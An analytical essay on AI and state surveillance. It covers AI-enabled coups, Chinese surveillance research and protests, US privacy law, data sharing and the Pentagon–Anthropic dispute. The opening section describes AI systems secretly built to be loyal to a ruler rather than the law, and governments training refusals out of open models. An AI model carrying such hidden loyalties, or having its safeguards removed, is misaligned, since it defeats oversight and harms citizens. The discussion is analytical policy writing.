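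*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could almost entirely remove the check that officials place on rulers. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. AI systems that did the same work better than the best human experts would let a ruler manage without them. He could make the systems loyal to himself instead of the law, or somebody could build in a hidden loyalty that other users did not notice. A small group might also keep the strongest systems to itself, which would give it an advantage in weapons, planning and hacking that no rival could match. The researchers think such a coup could happen even in established democracies, and that the people most likely to attempt one are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

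Officials have refused orders less often than this argument may suggest. Dutch civil servants kept maintaining their registers under occupation, and the police in Xinjiang filled the camps. But rulers avoid giving orders that they expect people to refuse, and those cases don't appear in the record. A ruler who was sure people would obey might give orders that no one has given before.

The argument is also premature for physical force. ICE needed thousands of recruits to double its arrests, and software cannot hold a prisoner. Until robots can do such work, a ruler who relies on arrests will need people willing to make them. Software can replace people more easily in desk work. The US Justice Department, which employs the country's immigration judges, dismissed dozens of them in 2025. Replacing them meant months of recruiting and training, whereas a ministry needs only a minute to copy a program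 that drafts rulings.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *AI-enabled coups* also appeared, argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it to hand that power over, and cannot easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. This might deter a cautious plotter, but it would matter much less to an official who only wanted a program to turn some codes red, because that task is too narrow to give the program any power of its own.

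AI systems can refuse orders too, if their developers train them to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies do this, and that outsiders test models for hidden loyalties. Training a model to refuse works only while the company controls it, because a government that runs its own copy of a freely available model can train the refusals out.

Officials also sometimes obstruct good policies and carry out bad orders. County governments in Hunan switched off Zero Trust, a system that was looking for corruption among their own officials. An elected government that replaced such officials with software might serve its citizens better. In Zhengzhou, none of the five people who gave the depositors red codes is known to have objected. They faced punishment because the depositors could publish their screenshots, which angered strangers who read about them.

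## What surveillance has done to protest

The officials who turned the Henan depositors' health codes red knew exactly whom they wanted to stop, yet about a thousand people gathered in Zhengzhou a few weeks later. Because protests that surveillance prevents can't be observed, researchers have tried to estimate its effect by comparing Chinese cities and counties that bought different amounts of it or bought it at different times. They disagree about how much of the effect comes from the technology and how much from the people who visit residents at home.

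### Informants and watch lists

In his book *The Sentinel State*, Minxin Pei argues for the importance of people in surveillance. In a 2024 interview with The Diplomat, also titled *The Sentinel State*, he says a dictatorship can repress resistance in two ways. It can respond to open resistance with arrests and force, which is expensive and may fail if soldiers refuse orders, or it can use informants, surveillance and intimidation to stop resistance before it starts. Pei thinks prevention costs less and works better, though it takes a lot of labor.

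Minxin Pei calculates in *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024) that China would need about 8.5 million secret police to match East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, but it has only about two million uniformed police in total. The Communist Party instead spreads surveillance among police, universities, state firms and neighbourhood committees, and special party committees at every level coordinate it. Using the yearbooks that most Chinese counties publish, Pei estimates that *xinxiyuan*, the most general category of informant, make up 0.7–1.1% of the population, or 9.8–15.4 million people, most of them unpaid. The estimate excludes the more specialised informants whom the police recruit.

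The police keep one main list of people to watch, called Key Populations, and local authorities keep another, called Key Individuals, which includes repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of banned religious groups. Pei estimates that the two lists together cover 7.3–12.7 million people, under 1% of the population. According to Asia Experts Forum's *Professor Minxin Pei on his book "The Sentinel State"*, the police list has about five million names, including former prisoners, who stay on it for five years. Only about 3% of the people on the police list, or 150,000, count as political threats. The police dislike the programme because it requires visits and paperwork, and because it goes by where people have their household registration, which is often not where they live.

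Close surveillance is labour-intensive. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Doing this for all 150,000 political targets would take 750,000 people, equal to more than a third of the uniformed police. Doing it for everyone on both lists would take at least 36 million. Pei warns that an economic slump could overwhelm the system if it drove another 1% of the population to protest.

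Pei's figures are rough, since he extrapolates from the counties that happened to disclose such numbers. They also count informants without showing how much each one reports, and the grid workers who photographed litter to fill a quota would also have looked productive in a yearbook. Pei acknowledges that the technical details of China's surveillance are secret and that outsiders know mainly what equipment the government has bought. His evidence therefore supports the claim that people do much of the surveillance better than it supports the claim that machines do little of it.

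### More arrests and less welfare

Other researchers have used the equipment purchases to measure what the technology adds. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts with a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from people who are mildly dissatisfied, so he has to keep nearly everybody content, for instance with welfare. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

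Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme that different places completed at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase put street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

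Xu compares changes in counties with the system to changes in counties without it. If arrests rise by three in the first group and by one in the second, Xu attributes two of the three to the system, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. County governments whose prefectures had completed the first phase spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts. For arrests, Xu used a database of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission, with 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. The average county had 0.13 cases a year. Pilot counties had about 0.1 more than others, so their number nearly doubled, but across all 660 counties this is only about 60 extra prisoners a year.

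Where the first phase was complete, security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more per county than elsewhere, while welfare spending grew by 31 million less and agricultural spending by 10 million less.

These results fit Xu's theory, but they measure arrests and budgets, so they cannot show whether there were fewer protests. The ministry also gave awards to places that finished the first phase early, and their police may have been better funded or more motivated to begin with. Xu's lower estimate is meant to correct for this. The weakest evidence is on public goods, and includes a 12% smaller cotton crop in the camera counties, which Xu reads as a sign of less government support for farming. Street cameras are an unlikely cause, and the pilot counties may have been moving away from farming anyway. By 2017 the gap in arrests had closed. Xu suggests that police had already arrested most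 of the activists, or that people had learned to hide.

### Face recognition and bad weather

The effect of surveillance on protest is hard to measure because police buy surveillance where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though cameras cause unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with face recognition firms. They found that police bought more of the software in the quarter after unrest in their city.

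To get round this, they used the weather. Unrest is more likely under some conditions than others, and local officials cannot choose the weather. The researchers had an algorithm find which conditions, such as thunder on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, went with more unrest. They then asked whether the same weather led to less unrest in cities that had already bought more face recognition. In simplified form, they estimated

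unrest = β₁ × software + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × software) + city effect + quarter effect

All variables are in standard deviations, a unit for how much a quantity typically varies. In a city with an average amount of software, a one-unit rise in unrest-prone weather increases unrest by 0.92 units (β₂). In a city with one unit more software, the increase is 0.23 units smaller (β₃ = −0.23), or 0.69, a reduction of a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Neither cameras without the software nor face recognition bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals had this effect, which makes it less likely that the software is just a sign of a well-run city.

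Police departments that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is the best evidence against Pei's emphasis on labour, though it covers only police, who are a small part of the workforce he describes.

Although the weather varies at random, cities chose whether to buy face recognition. A city that bought it could have recruited more informants at the same time, and the contract data would not show this. Only about a quarter of the unrest episodes were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott, but the results were similar for each type. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

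### How cameras and people work together

Newer data also show face recognition doing more than cameras alone to limit protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but the number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored places, though there were signs that some had only moved a little further away. These are correlations, with nothing like the weather data in *AI-tocracy* to rule out other explanations, but the two papers agree on the main point, that cameras mostly move protests to other streets while face recognition lets police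 identify organisers and visit them beforehand.

Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, found that both cameras and human agents, such as grid workers and neighbourhood patrols, were associated with fewer protests. But only a larger number of agents was associated with a lower chance that a complaint would grow into unrest. An agent can promise a resident that somebody will look into her complaint, or warn her about the consequences of protesting. Many neighbourhoods score agents out of ten each month. An agent loses one point for neglecting visits or records, but two to five for failing to settle a complaint before it becomes collective action. Guo gives no effect sizes, and governments do not place agents at random.

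The sociologist Han Zhang combines the two explanations. Zhang argues that agents used to avoid tedious or risky work because their superiors could not see what they did, and that technology now lets the government monitor them. Grid workers carry phones that track their movements and must upload live photographs from their rounds. Zhang's team collected 51,611 procurement contracts and found that cities that monitored grid workers in this way had fewer protests, according to *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), a summary from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center. The summary does not give the size of the effect. Phone tracking can prove that a worker walked her route, but not that she noticed anything.

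In *Information capacity and social order* (2022), Huirong Chen and Sheena Greitens describe a different role for technology. Chinese officials already had plenty of information, but it was held by separate agencies, which officials call "information islands". New platforms combined these records, so superiors could see more easily who had failed to act, and local governments became better at defusing disputes. Chen and Greitens explain how this happens but do not estimate how many protests it prevents.

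*Engagement without Resolution* (He, 2025) draws on interviews, government reports and media coverage to argue that passing problems down to local workers could undermine the handling of everyday disputes. The complaints of Yibin's grid workers fit this argument.

Pei and the economists can both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Pei asks what the system could not run without, while the studies of purchases measure what one more contract adds in a city that already has informants, watch lists and police. Together, their findings suggest that a government without such a network would gain much less from the same cameras. Pei expects this in countries that import Chinese equipment, since they cannot import the Communist Party's organization with it.

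### Staying quiet

Surveillance can prevent a protest without any arrests, because most people will join one only if enough others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much this matters in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose 100 people have a grievance. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already there, another needs two people, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first protester brings out the second, those two bring out the third, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If a new camera makes the second person slightly more cautious, so that she also needs two others, the first protester stands alone and everyone else stays home, although their opinions have hardly changed.

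People also hide their opinions, so those who might protest don't know how many others agree with them. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg measured this in China in 2019 with an indirect survey method. People in one group see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same three plus one about supporting the government. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, for example, about 60% agree with the extra statement, but nobody has revealed their own view. The share of people expressing support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when they were asked directly than the method implied. This shows that people censor themselves, but not that cameras or software are the reason, because they could equally fear a neighbour.

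A sudden change in what people know about surveillance gives better evidence. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by nearly 30% after the Snowden leaks of June 2013. Reading the articles was legal, and most of the readers had presumably done nothing that would interest the NSA.

The effect may not last. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) studies two Chinese surveillance pilots that happened to coincide with national social surveys. New surveillance made people follow everyday rules more, but the effect faded as they got used to it and revised their idea of the risk. Adding more surveillance did not restore the effect to its initial level. Owners in Monrovia reacted similarly to the threat of enforcement. Because the evidence comes partly from surveys, some of the change could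 be in what people were willing to admit.

Digital surveillance also offends people less than an informant would. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) found, in an experiment with college students in two regions of China, that learning about digital surveillance damaged people's trust in one another less than learning about in-person surveillance. Support for surveillance also depends on how the government describes it. Guo found that support rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale when people read that cameras help to look after children and the elderly. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) found, in experiments with more than 2,000 people, that support fell when people learned that the state wanted control.

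### The blank-paper protests

China's surveillance failed to prevent protests in more than a dozen cities in November 2022. On 24 November a fire in a high-rise in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that Covid restrictions had kept the victims from escaping. Over the following weekend crowds gathered in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres away, and in Beijing and other cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber 2025) describes these as probably the largest anti-government demonstrations since 1989.

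The Chinese government could follow people's movements through health codes and phone records more closely than ever before. But its watch lists covered known petitioners and activists, and many of the protesters were students and young professionals with no such record. The protests also had few organisers whom police could have detained in advance. The fire gave people all over the country the same grievance on the same weekend, so in Granovetter's terms it lowered many thresholds at once. Videos of the first crowds then showed others that they would not be alone. Some people shared these videos on foreign apps, using software to get round the country's internet controls, while others used flyers and graffiti in toilets, according to Mind Matters (2022). People were also protesting against the government's tracking and confinement.

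Finding the protesters afterwards was much easier. The *New York Times* reported that a man named Zhang went to the Beijing protest in a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket to shake off plainclothes police. Police phoned him the next day and said his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, although he had not given them his address.

The difference comes from how rare protesters are among the people police must search. Suppose 1,000 people protest in a city of 22 million. Before the protest, police have to pick out one person in 22,000. Afterwards, if 20,000 phones connected to the nearest masts that evening, one in 20 belongs to a protester. Excluding people who live or work nearby, or who passed through within half an hour, might leave 2,000 phones. At 15 minutes a call, police could phone all the owners in 500 hours, about a day's work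 for 60 officers.

Police released most of those they questioned but held some for months, which was enough to frighten the others. Cao Zhixin, an editor at Peking University Press who had attended the Beijing gathering, recorded a video asking the public not to let her disappear. Police detained her in December 2022 and released her on bail in April 2023. Officers also filled the protest sites and searched the phones of passers-by for foreign apps, and the street protests largely stopped within days.

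On 7 December the government dropped most of its testing, health-code and quarantine rules. The protests probably hastened this decision but don't fully explain it. Officials had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, local governments were running out of money for testing, and the country was recording about 40,000 infections a day, more than its quarantine system could contain. The government met many of the protesters' demands on Covid but none of the political demands that some of them had made.

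### Police with language models

The data behind Xu's arrest figures end in 2017 and those in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, so neither can show what police can do with LLMs. Weber reports that officers can now search hundreds of thousands of cameras by describing a person in ordinary words, such as someone in a green hoodie. Weber also describes a city management system that Lenovo introduced in March 2025, which can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Lenovo chose the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang to try it first.

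Weber imagines a police officer telling an AI system to make sure that a protest does not happen again. The system would identify everyone who took part, bar them from public transport for two days and message their friends to warn them off. Weber does not measure what these systems have done so far, but the parts exist, and software can do most of the work cheaply. The Chinese police still describe their programs as "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and their patrol robots are allowed to point out suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone.

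These tools would have made it quicker to find Zhang. They would have helped less on the weekend of the fire, when most protesters had not planned to protest until they saw others doing it. Officials could have used a model to scan everyone's posts and learned within hours that anger was rising across the country, but they would still have had to choose between sending police and lifting the restrictions.

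Officials had much more warning in autumn 2024, when students in Zhengzhou took up cycling 65 kilometres at night to the old city of Kaifeng to eat dumplings. The students waved national flags and made no demands. The authorities could watch the rides on cameras and drones for weeks, but tens of thousands of riders still took them by surprise one night in November. Police closed cycle lanes, universities restricted students from leaving campus, and bike-hire companies announced that their bicycles would lock if anyone rode them out of Zhengzhou.

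## Legal limits that relied on the cost of looking

Police in Beijing could find protesters afterwards because phone companies had already recorded where everyone's phone was. American companies keep the same kind of records, but a U.S. court can stop the police from using them. For most of the twentieth century, American law set few limits on following people in public or gathering open records about them, though officials seldom did either because both took so much work.

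### Practical obscurity

Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. A record is open to anyone who asks, but finding it takes so long that hardly anyone does. The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS News correspondent and a press group had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had said that organised criminals dominated the family's company, which had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three of the four after they died, but withheld Charles Medico's.

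The FBI held "rap sheets", summaries of a person's arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. The journalists argued that Medico's rap sheet was not private, because everything on it was already public in some courthouse or police station. All nine justices sided with the FBI. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven of them, saw a "vast difference" between what a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might find and a computerised summary kept in one place. A reporter who spent a day in each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties would need more than twelve working years to check one man, while the FBI could do it with one search of its files.

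The ruling kept Medico's rap sheet from journalists but did not stop officials from using it. Police, courts and prisons already used rap sheets, and Congress had opened them to banks and licensing offices. Practical obscurity protects people from their government only while its records are scattered.

### The price of following someone

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search, and a judge grants one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In 1983 the Supreme Court decided that officers who followed a car with the help of a hidden radio beeper had not carried out a search, because anyone could have watched the car on the road. In 2012 it considered the case of Antoine Jones, whose car FBI agents had tracked for 28 days with a GPS device. All nine justices called this a search, but the majority did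 so because agents had attached something to his car. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". A month of constant surveillance used to take a large team, so police kept it for exceptional cases.

Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. Following a driver through a city without his noticing takes about five cars, one for each direction he might go and one to get ahead of him. At $5 an hour to run each car, this costs 5 × ($50 + $5), or $275 an hour. Two agents spend an hour fitting a GPS device and an hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service charges $40 a month. The total is $240 whether they track the car for a day or four weeks.

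| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| Phone company, most expensive of three | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone company, cheapest of three | $30 | $0.04 |

Bankston and Soltani propose that a new technique should count as a search if it costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less. This fits the Court's decisions, since tracking with a beeper cost more than a third as much as tailing with five cars, but nearly 300 times as much as tracking with GPS. They admit that the figure of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A bigger problem is that they compare each technique mainly with the generation before it. If three successive techniques each cost a fifth as much as the last, the price would fall from $275 an hour to $2.20 without any of them counting as a search.

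The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to their view in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). A man arrested for a string of shop robberies in Michigan and Ohio had given the FBI some of his accomplices' phone numbers. Prosecutors then obtained 12,898 records of where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been over 127 days, which placed it near four of the robberies. To get the court order for the records, they only had to show reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant.

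The government relied on two 1970s decisions in which the Court held that people cannot expect privacy in their bank records or the numbers they dial, because they give this information to a company. By five votes to four, the Court refused to extend this to location records. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people do not really choose to share their location, because a phone logs it whenever it is switched on. He also noted that police could look up anybody's past movements "at practically no expense". Since then, police have generally needed a warrant for such records. Carpenter's conviction stood because a lower court found that the FBI had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

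In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to searches that start from a place instead of a suspect, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had asked Google about every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the crime, then narrowed the list to three people. Google's records were accurate to about 20 metres and included a new position roughly every two minutes. The government argued that the period was too short to count as a search, but the 6–3 majority replied that even a brief record can reveal a great deal. Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that the ruling does not ban police from getting location histories.

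Even when location data cost almost nothing to collect, someone had to study them, and Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of that work. At five seconds for each of Carpenter's 12,898 records, an analyst would need about 18 hours, or $900 at their rate for an agent. That is nearly four times their estimate for a month of GPS tracking. Even a capable language model could read the same records for about a dollar. In 2014, their rule depended mostly on the difference in cost between following someone and tracking them, but a cheap way of reading the results is just as large a change.

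Roberts also wrote that the Court was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. This exemption was easy to defend when hardly anyone looked at the footage. Ball writes that London has cameras everywhere but nobody watches the footage, even when the victim of a bicycle theft wants them to. Software that finds one face in all the footage can reconstruct a person's movements without phone company records.

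### Rules that keep files apart

Some limits were deliberate. In 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale recommended that the US government bring its agencies' statistical data together in a National Data Center. Researchers could not easily combine data held by different agencies, and some old tapes and cards might be lost. The economists wanted the data for statistics, but linking two agencies' records about the same person requires a way to identify that person. At hearings in 1966, Cornelius Gallagher, a congressman from New Jersey, and his witnesses warned that the centre could become a store of dossiers on every citizen. Congress never approved it. The agencies kept buying computers, so a few years later they could have exchanged the same data without the centre, and the protection came to depend on rules about sharing.

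The Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed a few months after Richard Nixon resigned, forbids federal agencies to disclose a person's record without her written consent unless a listed exception applies. It also lets people see their records and ask for corrections, and it requires agencies to publish a notice describing each system of records they keep. The widest exception allows disclosure for a "routine use" that is compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the data. Agencies define their own routine uses in these notices, which gives them a lot of discretion.

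In 1988 Congress added rules for comparing files by computer. Before an agency cuts off someone's benefit because of a match, it generally has to verify the result independently, tell the person and give them time to reply. Australia's Robodebt scheme skipped the independent verification, and Britain's child benefit checks in 2025 skipped much of it.

Germany's Constitutional Court went further in a case about a census planned for April 1983, which many people had threatened to boycott. The court suspended the census two weeks before it was due, and in December it ruled that people have a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that they can in principle decide who uses their personal data and for what. It reasoned that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may avoid lawful activities such as joining a demonstration, which harms democracy as well as them.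 It also held that computers meant no personal data was trivial any longer, because a harmless fact can become revealing when linked to others. Officials therefore need a law that states why they are collecting data, and they may not simply use the data for something else.

The court accepted most of the census but struck down a provision that let local authorities compare people's answers with their population registers and correct the registers. Germany held the census in 1987 under a new law, and the ban on using answers this way still applies. Statisticians who find wrong register entries, as they did in 2022, may not tell a town hall which ones they are. These errors stay in the register so that people can answer the census without worrying about what another office will do with their answers.

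### The 2025 order and the lawsuits

In March 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025) to eliminate "information silos". According to the order, barriers to sharing data between agencies cause duplication and make it harder to find overpayments and fraud. Agency heads must give designated federal officials prompt access to all unclassified records and let agencies combine them. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) says this extends to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even when a third party holds the database.

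An executive order cannot repeal the Privacy Act, so the question went to the courts. Staff of Elon Musk's DOGE had received access to millions of files at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records. On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that this broke the law, according to Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group on the winning side. She has not yet decided on a remedy, and the government argues that none is needed, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid* reports that another judge has let a proposed class action over federal employees' data proceed.

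The June 2026 ruling against the expanded SAVE system, which had wrongly flagged citizens as foreigners, extended beyond federal employees. The judge found that the administration had unlawfully created a centralised database of Americans' private information, according to WCBI's *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* (2026). But the Supreme Court had already let DOGE see Social Security records in June 2025 while a separate lawsuit continued.

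These cases show that the Privacy Act still has force, though it works slowly. Judge Cote's final ruling came 21 months after the administration took office. Even if a court makes officials delete their copy of a file, they still know what they learned from it. In December 2025 a member of the House introduced *H.R. 6749* (2025), which would write the order into law.

### What separation costs

Some good evidence supports the government's case for joining files. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted about $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 fiscal year. Some went to dead people, because the Treasury, which sends out most federal payments, had no access to the Social Security Administration's full list of deaths. Congress gave it access for three years from December 2023. In the first five months the Treasury prevented or recovered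 more than $31 million, and it expected to gain $215 million over the three years. Identifying dead claimants this way raises no reasonable privacy objection.

That $215 million is about $72 million a year, or less than 0.05 per cent of improper payments. Many of the other improper payments involve missing paperwork or facts that are not in any federal file, such as which parent a child lives with. Better data sharing would recover more than this one list did, but estimates of total waste are a poor guide to how much it could save.

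Keeping government files separate also stops some people from getting money they are entitled to. About a fifth of Americans who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, do not claim it. Joining files can help. States compare lists of pupils with lists of families who receive food assistance, and children on both lists get free school meals without their parents having to apply. These families do not have to prove their income again, and children whose parents would have missed the form still get the meals.

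The watchdog group POGO objects to the 2025 order because it gives agencies "unfettered access" to records collected under safeguards. The school meals programme may offer a way to narrow the disagreement. It needs only two lists and a yes or no answer, so the official who runs the match doesn't need to browse families' files. The order lets officials search a whole system for waste without saying beforehand what they expect to find.

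Estonia has made this kind of limited exchange routine. Its agencies keep separate databases and query one another through X-Road, a shared network that logs each request. For much of their data, residents can check online which offices have looked it up, so a police officer who searches for someone out of curiosity leaves a record that the person can find. This replaces some of the protection that used to come from the effort of looking, though it does little against a government that openly authorises the search.

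### Buying records and banning uses

American agencies can also get around the need for a warrant by buying data. Many phone apps collect users' locations and sell them to brokers, who resell them. The Supreme Court's two location cases concerned records that police had forced a company to hand over, and government lawyers have argued that a purchase is not a search. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet use. Bolts' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once Surveillance* (2026) describes how police increasingly use commercial tracking data in prosecutions.

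Ball explains how purchased data can also identify the owner of an anonymous account. Someone who once linked a TikTok account to a shop for a discount, or signed in to a delivery service with X, may have tied that account to their name and home address in a dataset that an agency can buy.

Police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people, which weakens the argument that police should be allowed to buy any data an advertiser can buy. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

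The European Union's AI Act limits what governments do with data, however they got it. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human judgement that rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or from security cameras.

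Live face recognition by police in public places is also forbidden, but police may use it to look for missing people or victims of certain crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of serious offences. A country that wants these exceptions must pass its own law, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

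Two gaps matter more than these exceptions. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security or defence, and it lets police search recorded footage under looser conditions than live video, although the Beijing arrests show how useful recorded footage is for tracing people after a protest. Hungary came close to testing the Act in 2025, when parliament banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended, with fines of up to about €500. More than 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police announced that they would not fine them. The size of the crowd and the embarrassment of fining so many people seem to have protected the marchers better than the Act did.

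### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States, the most contested limit on domestic surveillance by AI in 2026 was a clause in Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, which barred the use of the company's Claude models for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The department argued that it should be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to relax the terms. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government could legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and that AI could now assemble them into a picture of anybody's life.

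The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using Claude in work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company and called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order let the department choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic by telling other companies to cut unrelated ties with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

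A month later a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in the parallel case, which concerned a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the judges voted 2–1 that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's political views. They wrote that it was up to the president and the defence secretary to decide how to balance the risks.

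The majority has a point, because voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and cannot remove them. But the dispute arose because the law on buying data left the question open, and neither court settled whether the surveillance would have been legal. A supplier's refusal, like an official's, makes surveillance harder only as long as the government cannot easily find somebody else to do the work, and other companies sell capable models.

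### Reading the government's files

AI's ability to read large amounts of text quickly also helps people who want to know what their government is doing. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo uses "scrutability" to mean the degree to which outsiders can understand officials, roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility. His example is a federal limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation to change. He argues that courts have responded to such complexity by taking power away from expert agencies, and that AI could instead let outsiders follow the experts' reasoning.

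If the 700,000 comments average 250 words each, one person would need nearly six years of working time to read them, while a small model could read them for about $25. At that price, a citizens' group could check whether the agency had answered the main objections, which previously only a large company or law firm could have afforded to do.

In California, the news site CalMatters uses AI to transcribe the legislature's hearings and link them to votes and campaign donations. Its reporters found that lawmakers often kill a bill by not voting, which leaves no vote against it on their record. The hearings were public, and the pattern had been obscure only because watching them took so much work.

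The tools are much less useful when officials hold on to the files. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies had a backlog of more than 260,000 requests at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, and even a tool that reads very quickly has to wait for the records. AI could also shorten the backlog. The State Department has used software to help decide which 25-year-old diplomatic cables to declassify, and in trials the software agreed with human reviewers more than 90% of the time. But each agency decides whether to use such software, and agencies rarely make it a priority to release embarrassing documents quickly.

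Caputo proposes rules that would create some of the missing records. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A big enough change to the model would require a new public procedure, and judges would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, 445 of them "high-impact", so the rules would produce many records.

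Robodebt is a hard test for this proposal. A dossier that described its averaging rule would have exposed the mistake, but a requirement that applied only to AI would not have covered the scheme, because it used simple arithmetic. An outsider would have needed the legal advice itself to learn of the government lawyers' warning, and governments usually keep such advice confidential.

The agencies that watch people most closely are the hardest to oversee. Privacy International found that British governments exempt the intelligence services from many of the AI rules they adopt, and the EU's exemption for national security has a similar effect. Even with the best AI model, an outside auditor would still be working from leaks and purchase notices.
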